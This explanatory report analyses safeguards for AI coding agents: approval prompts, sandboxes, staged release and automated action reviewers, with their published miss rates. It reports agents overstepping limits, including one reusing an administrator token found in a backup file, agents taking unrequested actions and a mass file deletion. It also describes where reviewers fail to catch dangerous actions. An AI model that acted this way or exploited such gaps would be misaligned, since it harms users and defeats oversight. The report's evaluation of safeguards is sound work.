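*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. In 336 of them, a system based on generative AI itself took the action. The share that involved actual harm was 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

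These percentages are shares of published reports, not of the occasions on which people used an agent, so, as Kumar and colleagues explain, they aren't evidence that approval prevents harm. Many reports come from security researchers who showed that an attack was possible without hurting anyone. In the full registry, only five of the 285 research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed weaknesses involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records.

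The approval group contained two records from that second category, while the fully autonomous group contained 33. The pattern may therefore mainly reflect what researchers chose to test and publish. Leaving out the largest source of reports raises the overall share with actual harm from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest raises it to 40%.

To compare risks, we need to divide the number of harmful incidents by the amount of use. Suppose there were 100 harmful incidents in ten million jobs run with auto-approve, and 50 in one million jobs run with approval prompts. The rates would be one in 100,000 and one in 20,000, so the rate with prompts would be five times as high even though there were half as many incidents.

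*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that can raise an incident count: greater risk per use, more use, and more reporting. For most AI systems, nobody can reliably separate these causes. Self-driving cars are an exception because companies testing them in California must report collisions, and the state has records of how far the cars drive.

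Total incidents can rise even when the rate per mile falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving American cars at SAE Levels 3 to 5 fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3 times, so total incidents nearly doubled. These figures are rough because the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from Waymo's announcements. In the model, the total also rises while the rate falls when a better agent does three times as much work.

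Rare disasters are hard to compare even when mileage is known. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that showing a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. This is one reason crash data on Level 2 cars have not settled whether supervised autonomy is worse than either extreme.

Software has no obvious equivalent of the mile. A session may last two minutes or all day, and a tool call may read a file or delete a database. Miles vary too, for example between motorways and cities, but much less than sessions do. If agents on auto-approve do five times as much work per session and cause three times as many incidents, they are more dangerous per session but safer per unit of work.

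*Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* describes an attempt to compare an index of incidents with an index of AI use. The usage index combines the number of users, the amount of text processed and spending. The incident index mixes actual harms with claims made in lawsuits and attempts at misuse, including some that companies stopped. The paper calls the incident index very noisy and says three annual figures are too few to establish a trend.

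Auto-approve was on in 28% of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and users start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that auto-approve adds no risk, because the reports cover several products and some may not mention the setting. People may also choose auto-approve mainly for safer work, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

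Better usage records would still leave out errors that nobody noticed. A collision is hard to miss, but if a program leaves out refunds, nobody will report the error until someone checks the bills. A team that supervises its agents closely will find more of these errors and may report more of them, so its agents could appear less safe than those of a team that never checks for them.

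## Safeguards that do not depend on constant attention

People miss many of an agent's errors even when they are looking for them, so a team may want safeguards it can set up in advance. It can require approval only where a mistake would be permanent, limit what the agent can access, release its work gradually, or have another program check its actions. A driver has few such options and, unlike a software team, cannot test an action on a copy first.

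### Approval only for irreversible actions

An agent that asks before every action mostly asks about actions the user could easily reverse. A team can drop those prompts and keep only those for payments, messages to other people and deletions without a backup. This mainly helps the user keep supervising over time, because there are far fewer prompts to read and more is at stake in each.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions. Eight are irreversible, which is about the share Anthropic found, and one of those eight is a mistake. At a minute per action, a user who checks everything spends almost 17 hours looking for one mistake in 1,000 actions, while a user who checks only the irreversible actions spends eight minutes looking for one in eight. If the low-prevalence effect applies to approval prompts, the second user should also be more likely to recognise the mistake.

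*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes some companies that already work roughly this way. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, lets Claude Code write code without his approval, but when it reviews a colleague's code, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let Claude Code send emails or Slack messages on its own. Chad Kunsman of Gusto checks every action by hand when he works on systems that customers are using. Anthropic chose these customers, so their stories show that the arrangement is practical but not how much harm it prevents.

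Fewer prompts won't help much if people still approve them without reading. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even early in a session, so the team has to explain in each remaining prompt what the action will do. The team also has to know which actions are irreversible. Even then, this safeguard won't catch reversible mistakes that do damage before anyone reverses them.

The software also has to enforce the prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with written rules and with a gate that blocks forbidden requests. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. In runs with neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60. One agent made a forbidden request seven times, even using an administrator's token it had found in a backup file, and the gate blocked it every time. The PocketOS agent had also found a token, but nothing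 blocked it from using it. The study is small and reaches no formal verdict, so it illustrates the difference between a rule and a gate but doesn't measure it precisely.

Written limits can still make a large difference. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs to test whether agents do more than users ask on harmless tasks. According to a research review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the share of Claude Code runs with unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the instructions no longer stated what the agent was allowed to do. A user who forgets to state these limits may lose most of their protection.

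### An interface that shows what can be undone

Users might supervise better if they could see which actions are reversible. Yang, Pu and colleagues (*Task-State Governance*, 2026) built TaskVM, an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications. It labels actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. It also shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the application currently displays. A user postponing a meeting, for example, can mark a flight booking as off limits. A separate checker examines new screenshots before a task counts as finished.

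Thirty-seven people supervised recorded agent runs, using TaskVM for some tasks and a chat interface for others. Because the runs were recorded, the agent's errors and their timing were set in advance.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 s | 65.7 s |
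| Correct interventions at the critical moment | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 |
| Correct interventions by the end | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

People felt more in control and trusted the agent more, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference in time was not significant, and people intervened no more successfully. This is worrying because trust without better detection produces complacency.

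The two interfaces had identical success rates, but nobody succeeded with both, which would almost never happen by chance at these rates. The tasks or their order may have determined who succeeded, so the result is weak evidence that the two interfaces work equally well.

In a separate test without human supervisors, an agent with TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent on the same model. The agent with TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long. Although TaskVM was designed around recovery, it restored the earlier state in only four of the six trials that tested this. The ordinary agent had no restore function.

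### Isolation and narrow permissions

Some safeguards make an agent's errors less harmful whether or not anybody notices them in time. Isolation confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and networks, which can keep it from reaching a database and deleting it. Narrow permissions limit what it can do in outside services, for instance by letting it read bookings but not cancel them. A team can also give it a copy of the data, so that a mistaken deletion affects only the copy.

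Most of a coding agent's work can fit inside such limits. By default, Codex can edit files and run local commands in a chosen folder, but it has to ask before going further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

Permissions can also narrow as the work proceeds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which an agent that delegates a job can pass on some of its own permissions but never add to them. An agent that has read a confidential file may also lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. This helps prevent leaks, which nobody can reverse. Tallam tested the software that makes these decisions, but not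 a full system with live agents.

But isolation gets in the way of useful work. Anthropic calls its sandbox "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any job that needs network access breaks the isolation. People respond by loosening the limits. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that started with "python".

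A copy protects the original only if the agent cannot reach the original from the copy. In one case, folder links gave an agent that access and led to the deletion of 48,218 files.

Isolation also doesn't catch silent defects. A function that ignores refunds in the sandbox will ignore them in the live shop. The sandbox limits the harm an agent can do while it works, but somebody still has to check the result before customers depend on it.

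### Delayed and staged release

A team can lengthen the time budget by delaying an action's effect. Railway did this when it extended its 48-hour deletion delay to instructions from programs. For new code, a team can use a staged release, in which a small group of users gets the change first. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) says that Meta normally releases code in stages and monitors it for problems, ready to restore the previous version.

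Suppose a shop with 100,000 customers gives a new payment page to 1,000 of them first. If the page rejects every card, somebody will probably notice within minutes, and the other 99,000 customers will never see the problem. But if the fault affects one customer in 10,000, the chance that it affects anyone in the first group is only

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The team would probably see nothing wrong and release the page to everybody, harming about ten customers. Staged release therefore protects much better against common, visible faults than against rare or silent ones.

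Some work, such as responding to a cyberattack, can't wait for a delay or a staged release.

Meta also gives its AI coding tool more freedom in stages. The tool follows prewritten instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. Changes from a runbook can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no serious production incidents and few were reverted or rejected by people. Daily limits restrict how many changes can go through. A runbook's record is a better basis for trust than a user's impression after a good week, although a clean record doesn't rule out defects that nobody found.

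### Automated reviewers

At Meta, a system called RADAR chooses which code changes need a person's attention. It combines a risk score with checks by a language model. RADAR can accept a change automatically only if the model rates its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher and there is no sign of a bug or security weakness.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. In this example, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Reading the flagged changes first is sensible, but 40% of the harmful changes would still be unflagged.

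RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. Much of this difference must come from selection, because RADAR takes the low-risk changes and leaves the hard ones for people. A fair comparison would have RADAR and people review the same changes.

Other automated reviewers check an agent's actions before they happen. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder skip this check, partly because version control makes the edits easy to review. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

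The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier runs a more careful one. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

Anthropic published these error rates from its own tests in March 2026:

| Test cases | Error measured | Quick judgement only | Full process |
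|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look spares users many false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

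In Anthropic's August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Commands got past the testers nearly eight times as often as they got past auto mode. If auto mode led people to run eight times as many dangerous commands, about the same number would get through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode, another model judged the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

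Cursor's version, Auto-review, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption, Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The reviewer can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, which helps when a command reveals little about what it will do. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from internal use, plus synthetic dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak do not report how often it missed dangerous actions. The two percentages show that the reviewer rarely interrupts people, but not how well it picks out dangerous actions, since blocking 4% of actions at random could cause just as few interruptions.

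OpenAI's Auto-review checks Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. In the illustrative count of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720 and denied seven. The agent found another approach in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user had three decisions to make instead of 720. In a separate test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. OpenAI says the feature changes who reviews requests without granting the agent more permissions, because the sandbox's limits stay in place.

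All these figures come from companies that sell the products. An independent test of auto mode had much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear how much the agent was allowed to affect. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. Among the 160 actions that the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

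Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the current rates may also differ. No single miss rate can describe such a reviewer, because its performance depends heavily on how clearly users state what they want. People who give vague instructions and then leave the agent alone may get the least protection.

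### Who notices when the reviewer fails

An automated reviewer could recreate the same problem. If it usually makes sensible decisions, users have little reason to watch, and nobody may notice when it lets something dangerous through. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did before auto mode became the default. Zhou often runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when he would not have been watching to catch a mistake by the reviewer.

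Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user may then stop supplying information that would be useful even from an inattentive supervisor. A flaw in the classifier can also affect everyone who relies on it, whereas one user's lapse affects only that user's work.

The best reply to this objection is that developers can measure an automated reviewer's failures on recorded cases. They can run a new version on thousands of saved actions overnight, count its mistakes and correct it before anyone depends on it. Cursor ran the same cases repeatedly to find those where the verdict changed between runs. Nobody can test a driver this way, because the driver would get tired or remember the answers. In Anthropic's study, auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted, unlike the testers'.

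This reply largely answers the worry about vigilance. Somebody still has to check the reviewer, but a few specialists can do that during office hours, without every user having to stay alert all day.

It is less convincing about errors that nobody has recorded. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody refused or flagged are missing, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%. The result from Ji and colleagues shows how much findings can change with a new set of cases.

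Outside testers can find some of the missing cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to look for weaknesses in auto mode. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't the miss rate in ordinary use.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts on his weblog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that 11% of the planted commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Such isolation complements an automated reviewer well because it limits the damage from whatever the reviewer misses. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

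### The equivalents in cars

Cars also have automatic emergency braking, which acts whether or not the driver is watching, much as a classifier blocks an agent's command without needing the user's attention. In Cicchino's study, Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning had far fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without them.

Limiting where a driving system may operate is like giving a software agent narrow permissions. A manufacturer can restrict hands-free driving to certain motorways, which avoids junctions and most pedestrians. Cars can still encounter stopped vehicles there, which is what the BlueCruise cars hit. A software team can go further and give an agent an environment that contains no customer data.

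Driver monitoring, like a browser agent's watch mode, is meant to restore attention rather than make it less necessary. If monitoring fails, a software team can still rely on delays and backups, while a driver may have only seconds to react.

Stopping is also much easier for an agent than for a moving car. If Claude Code sends an action to Anthropic's server for review and gets no verdict, it blocks the action.

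### Safeguards that small teams may skip

Many of these safeguards require work before anything has gone wrong. To isolate an agent, someone has to create separate accounts, prepare test data and adjust the permissions for each new tool. A staged release needs monitoring, a way to run two versions at once and enough customers that a problem can show up in a small group of them. Meta's 60-day records are useful because its tools make thousands of changes, but a company with three programmers may never have enough data for such a rule.

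Large companies can also assign people to this work. Magnussen's team at Garner Health built standard workflows and telemetry, an automatic record of what the software does. He told Vorwerck that it would be "very dangerous" to let all employees build their own workflows without it. Small teams can easily put off such precautions, because the product works just as well without them until there is an accident. PocketOS, for example, had neither a narrowly limited token nor a recent backup of its own.

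An automated reviewer takes much less effort, since auto mode is now the default for most interactive Claude Code sessions. Small teams are therefore likely to have a reviewer that sometimes misses dangerous actions, but may not have the isolation and backups that would limit the damage.
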